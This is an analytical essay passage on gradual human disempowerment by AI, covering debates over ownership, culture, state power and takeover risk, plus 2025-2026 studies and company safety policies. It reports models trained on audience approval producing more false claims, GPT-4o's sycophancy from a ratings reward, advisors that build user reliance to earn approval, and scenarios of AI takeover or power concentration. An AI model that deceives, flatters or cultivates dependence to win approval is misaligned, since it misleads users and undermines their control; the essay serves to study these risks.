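### Owning the machines

Davidson argues that if machines do all the work, the income from them would by default go to the humans who own them, and that AI could invest the money on their behalf. If AI systems earned wages, competition might push those wages down to the cost of the computing the systems run on, because AI workers are easy to copy. They would then have nothing to save. If wages stayed higher, governments could tax them at more than 50% and give the money to people. Davidson expects wealth to become highly concentrated,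 since only a small fraction of people own much capital, but he doesn't expect all humans to lose it.

A commenter objected that the argument about AI wages would also prove that companies can never grow, because competition should push their revenue down to their expenses. But some companies earn more than they spend, reinvest the profit and gain a lasting advantage. Davidson agreed that AI wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to running costs, though he thought they might come close.

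Kulveit replied to Davidson that property is less secure than people in Britain or America tend to think, because it exists only as long as the state enforces it. Taxes depend on the state too, so both plans leave people relying on it more. He added that it is hard to own a slice of the whole economy while technology is transforming it. Davidson wondered why the state would matter more than it does now, since people's property already depends on it completely.

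A colleague answered on Kulveit's behalf that someone who loses their savings today can still go to work. Suppose a nurse earns $40,000 a year and has $40,000 in the bank. If the government seizes her savings, she loses the equivalent of a year's pay but keeps her salary. A neighbour who lives on a 5% return from $800,000 has the same income, but if the government seizes his money, he has nothing to live on. Full automation would put everyone in the neighbour's position, which would make a seizure much harder to survive, though not more likely.

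The same colleague observed that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in the leading private AI companies in 2025, even if an AI adviser told them to. Another commenter pointed out that these legal limits restrict AI systems at least as much as people. They are therefore a reason to expect a few well-placed investors to become extremely rich, rather than humans as a whole to lose out to machines.

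Kulveit also doubted that money collected in people's name would stay under their control. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, and its predecessors were collecting customs for the king in the thirteenth century. The king once had a good deal of say over the money and could spend it, but the monarch no longer controls it.

A reader replied that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed, James II defied it and was deposed, and later kings gave way peacefully because they knew what had happened to those two. The reader thought this looked more like a violent AI takeover that frightens other countries into surrendering. The example shows that a title can outlast the power it once stood for, but it gives less support to the idea that power could be lost without a fight.

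Davidson expects people who keep their money to keep their cultural influence. AI may produce most films and articles, but people would choose and pay for them. Those who fell for manipulative entertainment would visibly do badly, and others would copy the people who were flourishing. Kulveit thought this treated people's preferences as fixed, when culture largely creates them. He claimed that anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan influence what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times as rich as they are.

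In Kulveit's example, the influence still comes from other people. Davidson makes a similar point about AI, since humans would own the systems that produce the culture. But the owner of a clickbait company wants clicks, and human ownership has not prevented clickbait so far. Another commenter was more hopeful, because cheap AI could make persuasive material for every side. If defenders of human interests paid for only 1% of it, they might still make something just as entertaining, and people could then choose the message they preferred. This is plausible if there is a limit to how well any material can hold attention, and a small budget is enough to reach it.

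### Waiting until something goes wrong

Davidson argues that an AI takeover or a coup might become visible only when it was too late to resist, so people have to prepare for those now. Gradual drift could give them time to watch the process, understand it far better than anyone does today, and use powerful AI to help them respond. Everyone would have a strong reason to act if they were all about to lose everything. The slow adoption that Narayanan expects would give them even more time.

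Davidson also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long. People could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a human. If those systems were reasonably well aligned, each generation would help make the next one better aligned. If they were sabotaging the work, the danger would be a deliberate takeover. He can imagine a lasting middle case, in which the systems do whatever earns approval and have no interest in solving the problem, but thinks people would probably notice.

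The replies mostly accept that people would notice, but question whether they would act. A commenter on the 2025 paper compared the situation to climate change, where governments have had scientific warnings for decades and still done less than the warnings call for. The reader on the other side thought this made climate scientists' expectations sound bleaker than they are. The comparison fits drift in one important respect, because a country that acts alone bears the whole burden.

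One of the paper's authors thought that even obviously bad results might not make politicians change course. Some already tolerate terrible conditions for their citizens, partly because of incentives from their parties and from other states.

Votes should help, because a politician could campaign on the problem, but they may not be enough on their own. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 policy questions in the United States between 1981 and 2002. They found that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the majority generally lost. Yet those citizens lived in a rich and fairly free country throughout the period, so something besides winning policy disputes must have protected them. Kulveit and colleagues would say that the need for these citizens' work was part of that protection. If so, automation would remove it and leave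 people with votes, which protect them less.

Whether waiting is safe also depends on which steps people can reverse. A city that replaces its bus drivers can hire drivers again a few years later. A law that lets AI systems own property would be harder to repeal once those systems owned a third of the economy and paid for election campaigns. Davidson's argument therefore works better for jobs than for legal rights or armies, and some of the early work could be finding out which decisions people can reverse.

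### Handing over on purpose

Kulveit and colleagues mostly treat the transfer of decisions to AI as a loss. Davidson thinks it could be a great improvement, because people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent. He compares human control in a world of much wiser machines to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. He thinks that if AI were well aligned, refusing to hand over decisions could be a grave mistake. Handing them over might give people more effective control over their lives, as trusting a good surgeon does for a patient.

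Kulveit asked whom a government's AI systems would be aligned with. If they serve the state as an institution, the humans at the top may end up approving whatever the systems propose. If they obey a president personally, the country has moved a long way from a republic towards a dictatorship, and its citizens and officials would fight that. Davidson asked why leaders wouldn't see their own displacement coming and change the systems' goals. He also asked why an AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, which include protecting its people.

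An institution's official purpose may not determine much of what it does. A ministry of health exists to keep people healthy, but its budget may depend on waiting times, and an AI loyal to the ministry could concentrate on those. Kulveit thinks heads of large organisations already serve the organisation more than they direct it. To the extent he is right, loyal AI would make institutions better at what they already do, and how good that is for people would depend on the institution.

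Another commenter went further and argued that a peaceful decline in human power could be good. Few people regret what happened to Duvenaud's English aristocrats, because most other people gained. AI systems may turn out to have experiences and interests that matter morally. People could live as pensioners do now, on savings and government support, protected by law. Each of us is already far weaker than the rest of humanity combined, and most of us don't live in fear because of that.

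A critic asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitat. The comparison with individuals also overlooks that the law protects one weak person partly because everyone else is about equally weak and wants the same protection. If humans as a group were weak and AI systems were strong, the AI systems would not need those laws for themselves, and somebody would have to build in another reason for them to obey.

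The disagreement is partly about values, which no forecast can settle. Someone who cares only about how well people and other minds live could welcome a handover that went well, while someone who thinks people should govern themselves would still have lost something important. Both have reason to ask whether the handover could be reversed if it went badly, and whether anyone had good evidence about the AI beforehand. Davidson himself would want strong evidence of deep alignment before an AI-run company could operate without a human owner.

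### A few people in power, or none

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* concludes that the most convincing versions of the argument either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few humans holding all the power. Davidson struggles to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies would lose control of AI systems that obeyed them, since at worst they could sit in a bunker while the systems competed, then collect the winnings. Greenblatt likewise thinks a substantial concentration of power is quite plausible but doubts that all humans would be disempowered unless AI was misaligned.

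Davidson does think the paper identifies a new route to concentrated power. In this route, a small elite lets markets and competition take their course, and everyone else gradually loses their wages, their influence on culture and their hold over the state. Unlike in a coup, nobody sets out to seize control. The elite's greed is ordinary, and none of its members has to break a law.

One of the paper's authors could easily imagine the elite losing power too. A leader might accept a deal that keeps him rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which his AI can do as it pleases with what he owned. If enough leaders took such deals, the others would have to do the same to stay competitive. Leaders who tried to cooperate would also have to agree on how to divide the gains, and there is often no obviously fair way to do that. Davidson replied that a leader could just as well hand over to an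 AI that represented his interests. The author's scenario therefore works only if such an AI would be less competitive or the leader doesn't care what happens after he is gone.

Another participant argued that people's economic irrelevance makes the other dangers worse. Even terrible governments have mostly not killed or starved a large fraction of their citizens, because they needed them. If people were still needed, they might also survive fairly serious misalignment. On this view, drift should not be ranked against a takeover or a dictatorship as a separate danger, because it removes a safeguard against both.

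Several participants have nevertheless given estimates, and they cover quite different things.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | All humans lose power although technical alignment has succeeded | About a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment |
| A commenter on the 2025 paper | Gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power and loss of democracy, taken together | About 40% |
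| The same commenter | Scheming AI | About 20%, with direct takeover at about 10% after precautions |
| Critch, in 2021 | Human extinction this century after two or more cultures gradually give up control of their technology | At least 10% |
| Critch, in 2021 | A single takeover of the world | At most about 3% |

Davidson's estimate excludes the case he finds most distinctive, in which AI is somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power. It also excludes every future in which a few people stay in charge. The commenter's 40% includes those futures, so the two may disagree less than they seem to. If 36 of the 40 points were for a few people holding all the power and 4 were for everyone losing it, the commenter would think the first outcome nine times as likely as the second, close to Davidson's ratio.

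Critch's larger figure covers any extinction that follows a race to give up control, including one in which the AI systems are badly misaligned. It is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that he considers drift much more likely than takeover. Shulman objected that such a race would be hard to imagine without an extreme failure of alignment. Duvenaud's 70 to 80% is broader still and covers the loss of much of what humanity values by any route. All of these numbers are personal judgements rather than results from a model that others could check.

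Whether ten humans rule or none do may not matter much to a person who owns little and holds no office, though it matters more for choosing a remedy. Ten humans can be persuaded, bribed, overthrown or outlived, and some may be kind. But if the main danger is that they take everything for themselves, giving them perfectly obedient AI increases that danger.

### Four remedies

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure how much influence people still have. Zvi asked in response what anybody would do once a measurement showed a problem. One possible answer is to decide in advance. For example, a law could introduce a tax on automated companies if the labour share falls below 50%, so that voters would not have to win the argument again after losing much of their influence. A later government could repeal the law, but it would have to do so openly.

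Income is also easier to measure than control. Suppose officials approve 98% of what their AI recommends. The advice may be excellent, or they may have stopped reading it. Inserting a few deliberately bad recommendations would help show which. If officials caught nearly all of them, their approval would still be a real check on the AI.

Taxes on automation could replace lost wages, but people would then depend on the government for their income. Davidson suggests that the state use AI taxes to give everyone some capital, require them by law to invest it, and let them spend only what it earns each year. This would give them an income without needing new government payments every year.

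This would protect their income better than their influence. Suppose the investments return 10% a year and the economy grows by 8%. People who spend the whole return keep the same amount of capital while the economy grows to 47 times its size in fifty years, so their share of it falls by about 98%. To keep their share, they could spend only 2% of their capital a year, which on $500,000 is $10,000 instead of $50,000. A generous scheme could therefore leave people comfortable but with a shrinking share of influence, like Bostrom's party-goers.

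The tax may also be hard to collect. One commenter expected machine income to be as hard to tax as company profits, because an AI business could describe its own consumption as investment. Davidson thought this was a real way the economy could shift towards what AI systems prefer, whether or not anyone paid them wages.

AI delegates would represent individual people in negotiations, lawsuits and politics. Greenblatt thinks delegates that helped people use the power they already have would mostly solve the problem. Kulveit, whose own paper recommends delegates, argues in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerment* that they would not be enough, because companies and states would get delegates too and could afford much more powerful ones. If you sue a large company today, it can hire better lawyers, but they are still people, and you may outsmart them. A cheap AI model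 might have no such chance against the best one a company could buy.

How much this matters depends on the kind of dispute. If a landlord has clearly broken the lease, a cheap delegate may argue the case as well as an expensive one. But in a long negotiation with thousands of possible terms, the stronger side could find advantages that the weaker one never notices. Kulveit admits that nobody has a good theory of this. His research group tried to study it by having AI systems of different strengths bargain with each other, but had to cut the work to almost nothing for lack of money.

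Kulveit thinks equal delegates would not remove the difficulty, because a company can design its delegates to share information and work together, while the delegates of a million citizens have a million different aims. He concludes that people would also need something like a state whose purpose is to empower its citizens. A commenter proposed a version of this in which the government runs an equally powerful delegate for every citizen, and the delegates debate under fixed rules like an enormous parliament. Another critic of delegates expected any central system to be captured, for instance by a government that required delegates to put its laws first and then rewrote those laws. The critic also asked what a delegate could do for someone with nothing left to bargain with. Delegates are therefore most useful if people get them while they still have wages, savings and votes to defend.

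The remaining proposal is to plan points at which people must be involved, such as a board meeting before a company's AI makes a major commitment. In Critch's scenario, boards cancel such meetings to keep up with their rivals, so a rule requiring them would have to bind every company, and foreign rivals could still avoid it.

Such a rule would be least burdensome if it covered few decisions. Suppose an automated company makes 10,000 decisions a day and its directors can properly examine five. Reviewing five at random would achieve little, but reviewing those that nobody could later undo, such as closing the last department that can work without AI, might preserve most of what matters. Somebody has to pick out those decisions, and if the AI does it, the directors depend on its judgement again. The directors also need the time, knowledge and authority to refuse. Otherwise, they will be as ineffective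 as the officers in Critch's other story, who started a war on a false alarm.

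## 2025 and 2026: What experiments and usage data show

By late 2026, researchers had begun to test some of the claims that the case for drift depends on. They had studied whether competition rewards a model for misleading people, whether AI systems prefer offers written by other AI systems, and whether users hand over their own judgement. None of these studies shows a permanent loss of human influence across a society. Most cover single conversations or choices between two pieces of text, and showing such a loss would require following many institutions for years.

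### Training a model to win customers

Kulveit and colleagues claimed that where markets and politics already reward outcomes that hurt people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively. El and Zou (2025) tested a small version of this claim in *Moloch's Bargain*, whose title refers to Alexander's essay.

El and Zou used two small, openly available language models, Qwen and Llama. Each model wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for candidates, and social media posts about news stories. It wrote two versions of each message, and another model played 20 people with different life stories who chose between them. El and Zou then trained each model on the versions that the majority preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's reasons. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

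Afterwards GPT-4o, a larger model, checked messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or stories for false claims. These are the results for text feedback:

| Model and task | Contests won against its untrained version | False claims before training | False claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
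| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

False claims became more common in five of the six rows. El and Zou report the largest increase as 188.6%, for Qwen, whose false posts rose from about 17 in 1,024 to 49. Their 14% rise in deceptive marketing was from about 23 pitches to 27. In the abstract, they pair that rise with a 6.3% gain in sales, but the gain comes from the simpler training method, which raised deception by only 5.7%. Their headline figures for elections likewise combine one model's gain in votes with the other model's rise in disinformation.

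Two rows don't fit the idea of a bargain well. Qwen misdescribed more products after training but its sales barely rose, so some of the dishonesty may be a side effect of training on sales talk rather than something that won customers. Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and education, the models again won more contests. Misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric also increased again, but election disinformation did not change on average.

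GPT-4o agreed with human annotators on 88 of 100 sample messages. That is accurate enough to detect a tripling, but a change from 23 to 27 remains uncertain. El and Zou averaged three runs of this check, which shows how consistent GPT-4o's judgments were, but a second round of training might still have given different results.

Real people also compared the Llama sales pitches and preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. This is close to the simulated result, so the gain in persuasiveness was real. But the participants only read about the products and never received them. In one pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, which the product information did not mention. A real customer could return the case and leave a bad review, and American law forbids deceptive sales practices. The experiment therefore shows what happens when an audience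 rewards messages it cannot check. Readers of foreign news are closer to that position than buyers of watch cases are. In another example, the trained model raised the death toll of a bombing in Pakistan from 78 to 80.

El and Zou also tried to train an OpenAI model through the company's service, which rejected the job because it concerned elections. They found no comparable restriction on sales or social media. A supplier can thus block a harmful use for all its customers without putting any of them at a disadvantage to the others. But customers can still switch to open models like Qwen and Llama.

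### A reward for approval

A similar problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI said it had made several changes that each looked helpful on its own, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that together these changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

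OpenAI used the ratings as a proxy for whether the model helped people, but did not understand the proxy well enough. Results from its automated tests and a trial with a small share of users looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead with the release.

This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and it is hard to tell from it how much commercial pressure contributed. The case resembles Critch and Russell's X-corp, which kept whatever changes brought in more users, except that OpenAI reversed course once the harm was public. OpenAI could do this easily because it controlled the model and still had the previous version. The flattery was also so crude that users made fun of it. Milder flattery that people enjoyed without noticing would have passed the same trials without giving anyone a reason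 to complain.

### When the buyer is a machine

If AI assistants shop and read on people's behalf, sellers and authors will have to appeal to the assistants. In Critch's production web scenario, automated companies come to prefer one another as trading partners because they answer faster. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, including Kulveit, 2025) examined whether AI systems might also favor one another because they prefer the way machines write.

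The researchers collected descriptions of 109 products from a shopping site, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and summaries of 250 films, all written by people. Five language models from 2023 and 2024 wrote their own versions. Each model was then shown a human text and a machine text, and had to recommend one of the two products, papers or films described. Both texts in fact described the same item, so only the writing differed. Human judges were given the same choices without knowing who had written what.

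| What the text described | Writer | Models chose the machine's text | People chose the machine's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

The comparison with people is essential because the models might simply have written better descriptions. If so, people should have preferred those descriptions about as often as the models did, but this happened only with GPT-3.5's film summaries. However, Laurito and colleagues call the human comparison preliminary. It used just 13 judges, six for each kind of text, and they were research assistants, not real shoppers.

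Taking the figures at face value, suppose two shops sell the same lamp, one with a human description and one with GPT-4's. If assistants make a fraction *a* of all purchases, the shop with GPT-4's description gets

0.36 × (1 − *a*) + 0.89 × *a*

of the sales. When people do all the buying, it gets 36%. It overtakes the other shop once assistants make about 26% of purchases, although most buyers are still people and most of them prefer the human description.

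The order of the two texts also affected the models' choices. Laurito and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, so a model that always picked the first text would pick the machine's text exactly 50% of the time. A tendency to pick the first text can therefore hide a preference for machine-written text. If a model picks the first text in 80% of cases regardless of who wrote it, and picks the machine's text in 90% of the remaining cases, it picks the machine's text only 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58% of the time overall.

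The models in the experiment were not told who had written each text. In *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) therefore questioned whether they were responding to AI authorship itself. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Reply to Yu et al* that the human texts were not weak, since shops often hire professionals to describe their products and researchers write abstracts with great care. This makes it less likely that the models were just rejecting bad writing, but it doesn't show what they were responding to.

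*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) later reanalysed 21,828 individual choices from the same data to test whether each model favoured its own writing over that of other models. On average, models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than its general appeal would predict, with an uncertainty range from −0.8 to 4.6, which is compatible with no self-preference. The analysis would have detected a five-point self-preference 97% of the time, but it could have missed one of two or three points. Every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time.

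The models in this experiment seem to prefer the same kind of prose, and human sellers can cater to that preference by having an AI system rewrite their advertisements. One rewrite should work on many assistants. Laurito and colleagues call the cost of doing this a "gate tax", which falls hardest on people who cannot afford good AI systems. The tax makes people more dependent on AI, but a seller who pays it still owns the business and keeps the profit. They also describe a more speculative future in which AI agents trade for themselves and human traders gradually lose out. That would follow from this experiment only if the preference extended from the writing to the trading partner and persisted in newer models, neither of which has been shown.

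### Whether assistants leave people in charge

An assistant can also disregard its user by making a decision that the user should make. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 language models for this in *HumanAgencyBench*, using 3,000 simulated requests. They define human agency as a person's capacity to shape their future deliberately through their own actions. The test covers six behaviours that they think support it: asking clarifying questions, leaving the user's values alone, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning, and not posing as a friend, partner or professional adviser.

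Another model marks each answer, starting from ten points and deducting points for each fault. In one test, a statistics student wants help working out why a number keeps falling but asks not to be told the answer. Claude 3 Haiku asked what the number measured, suggested a small experiment, and got ten points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a newer and more capable model, explained the answer and got zero.

The models' overall support for agency was low to moderate, and it didn't consistently improve as they became more capable. No developer did well on everything. Anthropic's models had the best overall results but were the worst at leaving users' values alone. In that test, a simulated user cares more about something odd, such as palindromes, than about money, and the assistant loses points for steering the user back towards money.

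People can reasonably disagree with this scoring. An experienced user may prefer a good guess to a clarifying question, and someone worn out by a decision may want the assistant to make it. The assistant then loses points for doing what the user asked. Sturgeon and colleagues intended this because they wanted to distinguish supporting people from agreeing with them. They advise against treating the scores as a ranking or a target.

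Their test shows why "responding to what people want" is ambiguous in the argument about drift. People want an answer now, and they may also want to remain able to find one themselves. A company that competes for users can more easily measure how well it serves the first wish. But the requests were simulated, and most of the concern is about the effects of months of use, so we cannot learn from the scores whether any real person became less able to decide things.

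### What people hand over in conversation

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, so the figures are largely a company's findings about its own product. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had helped write "Gradual Disempowerment". The authors published their instructions for classifying conversations so that others could repeat the analysis on other assistants.

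They use "disempowerment" more narrowly than the theory of drift does. In their sense, people are disempowered to the extent that they hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act in ways that do not fit their values. Losing a skill counts only if it has one of these effects. By this definition, someone with no job and no political influence could be fully empowered.

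Nobody can tell a person's true values from a chat, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured potential. They looked for conversations in which Claude confirmed doubtful beliefs, or in which users asked it for moral verdicts or let it make personal decisions. To protect privacy, Claude models read the conversations and rated each one as none, mild, moderate or severe. Their ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases, but this counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe".

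Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude could seriously distort someone's view of reality, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily.

The rate per conversation says little about the rate per person. Someone who has three conversations a day has 1,095 in a year. If severe cases struck at random, the chance of at least one would be

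1 − (1 − 0.00076)<sup>1,095</sup>,

or more than half. They surely don't strike at random, because a few distressed people probably account for many of them. Then most users would never have such a conversation, while some would have one every week. Those two situations call for different responses, and a sample of separate conversations can't distinguish them.

About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software, which made up about 40% of all use. In one common pattern, users asked what to write to a partner or a date and sent Claude's words unchanged. In others, Claude assured users that they were under surveillance, or called someone a narcissist based only on the user's description.

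Some conversations showed signs of harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and often to have acted on it. In 0.018%, they seemed to have acted against their own values. Some of these users regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted, with remarks like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since few people return to a chatbot to report their regrets. But the study has no comparison group. A friend might also have called the partner a narcissist, and some users might have sent a worse message without help.

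### What the ratings reward

Sharma and colleagues looked at more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users had actually come to believe something false. Ratings were below average only when users had acted or judged against their own values, which they often said they regretted.

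This matters for competition between AI companies. A company that trains its model on user ratings will learn about a harm if the user notices it before rating the conversation. A user who is grateful to the model for convincing them of a conspiracy theory gives a thumbs-up, and the company concludes that the conversation went well.

Developers often train a separate "preference model" to predict which answers people would choose, and use its scores as the reward instead of raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and had the preference model pick the best from larger and larger groups. Picking from more answers did not make disempowering ones much more or less common, so the preference model neither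 amplified the problem, as raw ratings might have, nor corrected it.

Disempowerment potential in the rated conversations also rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. This could be an early sign of drift or reflect a change in who gives ratings. Suppose that 5 of every 100 rated conversations are worrying and 50 are complaints about plain mistakes. If a better model eliminates 40 of those complaints, 5 of the remaining 60 conversations are worrying, so the rate rises from 5% to over 8% even though people use the assistant in the same way. Sharma and colleagues mention this possibility but do not claim to know the cause. They found the same rise within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot explain all of it.

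Private habits in these conversations could also affect institutions and contribute to the wider drift. Before companies replace people with AI, they will probably employ people who work with it. If people who let the assistant make judgement calls get more done, they will win promotions and contracts, and more of the economy's decisions will reflect the assistant's judgements. This is still a hypothesis, and the low rates in conversations about software, the work people use Claude for most, give it little support there.

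### How reliance could grow

Sharma and colleagues could see only one conversation at a time, so they couldn't watch anyone's reliance on Claude develop. In August 2026, the mathematician Oberman approached the question in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* with a formal model of an AI system that can only give advice. People often consider such a system safe because they are free to ignore its advice.

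Let *ε* be the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each round it becomes

(1 − *δ*) × *ε* + *η* × (1 − *ε*),

where *η* is how strongly the latest message builds reliance and *δ* is how quickly reliance fades. If both stay constant, *ε* settles at *η*/(*η* + *δ*). With *η* at 0.10 and *δ* at 0.05, for example, the person ends up following the advice two thirds of the time. If reliance never fades, they end up following it always, however small *η* is. Oberman's example is a driver who starts by checking the directions an assistant gives, stops because they are usually right, and a year later could not find the way alone.

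The advisor in Oberman's model earns approval in each round. It can just answer the question, or it can also build reliance, which lowers its approval now but makes later approval easier to get. Whether building reliance raises total approval depends on how many rounds the session lasts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it loses the advisor 14.5 points in the first round and gains it one extra point in every later round. The advisor then ends up half a point behind in a 15-round session and half a point ahead in a 16-round session. The best strategy changes at the same point in Oberman's own worked example, where the advisor never builds reliance in 15-round sessions but does in 16-round sessions, even though the reward is the same.

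A company could therefore test an assistant in short sessions, find nothing wrong, and then cause the problem by giving it a longer memory. Customers like memory, so competition would encourage companies to add it. Oberman finds that checking the advisor's influence once, at launch, gives no useful protection. Wiping the advisor's memory often enough removes the incentive to build reliance, and an enforced cap on *ε* limits how much control the person can lose. Neither measure undoes the effects of advice the person has already followed.

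"Control" here means what a person could still be sure of achieving if the advisor gave the worst possible advice. A driver who follows honest directions everywhere has lost control in this sense even if she always arrives sooner. This standard is strict, but it fits the worry about what happens to people who depend on an assistant if it or its owner changes. Defining control by the person's own aims also lets Oberman avoid the dispute between Thorstad and Tarsney about which goals an AI system would have.

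The model leaves out a common way of using advice, which is to learn from it and make a different plan. For example, a driver may guess from a suggested detour that there is a traffic jam ahead and choose her own way round it. The model also leaves out changes in what people want, and it assumes the advisor finds the best strategy for earning approval. Nobody has measured *η* or *δ* for a real assistant, which would require following the same people for months.

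### How much AI companies still need people

The most direct way to test whether an institution still needs people is to see what it can do without them. For AI companies, both of the available figures come from the companies themselves. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development (September 2026), Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude directs the work while people supervise. The estimate should be read with caution because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and Laurito and colleagues found that models tend to favor what models write.

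Help Net Security reported the same month, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. This doesn't contradict the other company's figures, because the two companies measured different things, and an agent can lead a project and still get stuck several times.

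Suppose a company gives its agents 100 tasks that would each take an employee six hours, and 55 of them succeed only because a person steps in. If the staff walked out, the company would lose more than half of its results, so together they would still have a lot of leverage. But if each intervention takes ten minutes, they spend about nine hours on work that used to take 600. The company would still need human judgement, but it could get it from one or two people, who would be easier to keep happy than a hundred. We could therefore judge people's influence better from the hours they spend on such work, and from what happens to it when they are away, than from the share of projects that an AI system leads.

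## 2026: How AI companies acted when profit and caution conflicted

If greed and ignorance drive AI development, we would expect companies to drop safeguards that become expensive and to be repeatedly surprised by their own models. A company that voluntarily gave up money to be cautious would be evidence against the claim. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic provided examples of all three.

### The pledge to pause

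Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge. One executive said it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

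Anthropic (2026) gave three other reasons. First, it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer make a strong case that they were safe, but the tests did not show that they were dangerous. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Second, Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards planned for later models. The research organisation RAND considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

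That last difficulty would not by itself justify the change, because the old policy already called for Anthropic to stop if it could not put a safeguard in place. An impossible safeguard is a reason to drop the pledge only if stopping would be worse than continuing without the safeguard, which depends partly on what competitors do. Suppose nine careless developers each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster, one careful developer has a 1% chance, and their mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one disaster is about 17.5%. If the careful developer stops, the chance falls only to 16.6%, and if a tenth careless developer then takes over its customers, the chance rises to 18.3%.

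Any developer who believes it is more careful than the rest can make this argument. It also leaves out the possibility that a pause might persuade others, which was much of what Anthropic hoped for in 2023.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors, so it partly shows what Anthropic would do if its rivals stopped too. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* calls an earlier promise to slow down if every rival did so "a pledge that never has to be kept", since one of them would always refuse. A reluctant competitor and an indifferent one could both make that promise, and we could tell them apart only if their rivals agreed to slow down.

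### What a delay costs

Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Citing the company's stock market prospectus, Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. That equals 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic owes at least $417 billion of this however its business does, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

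Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, so a company that stops releasing models will soon have little that customers want to buy. In the third quarter Anthropic took in $16.96 billion, or about $184 million a day. If it released a model six weeks late and lost a tenth of its sales during those weeks, it would lose about $770 million, more than its operating loss for the whole quarter. The prospectus warns investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

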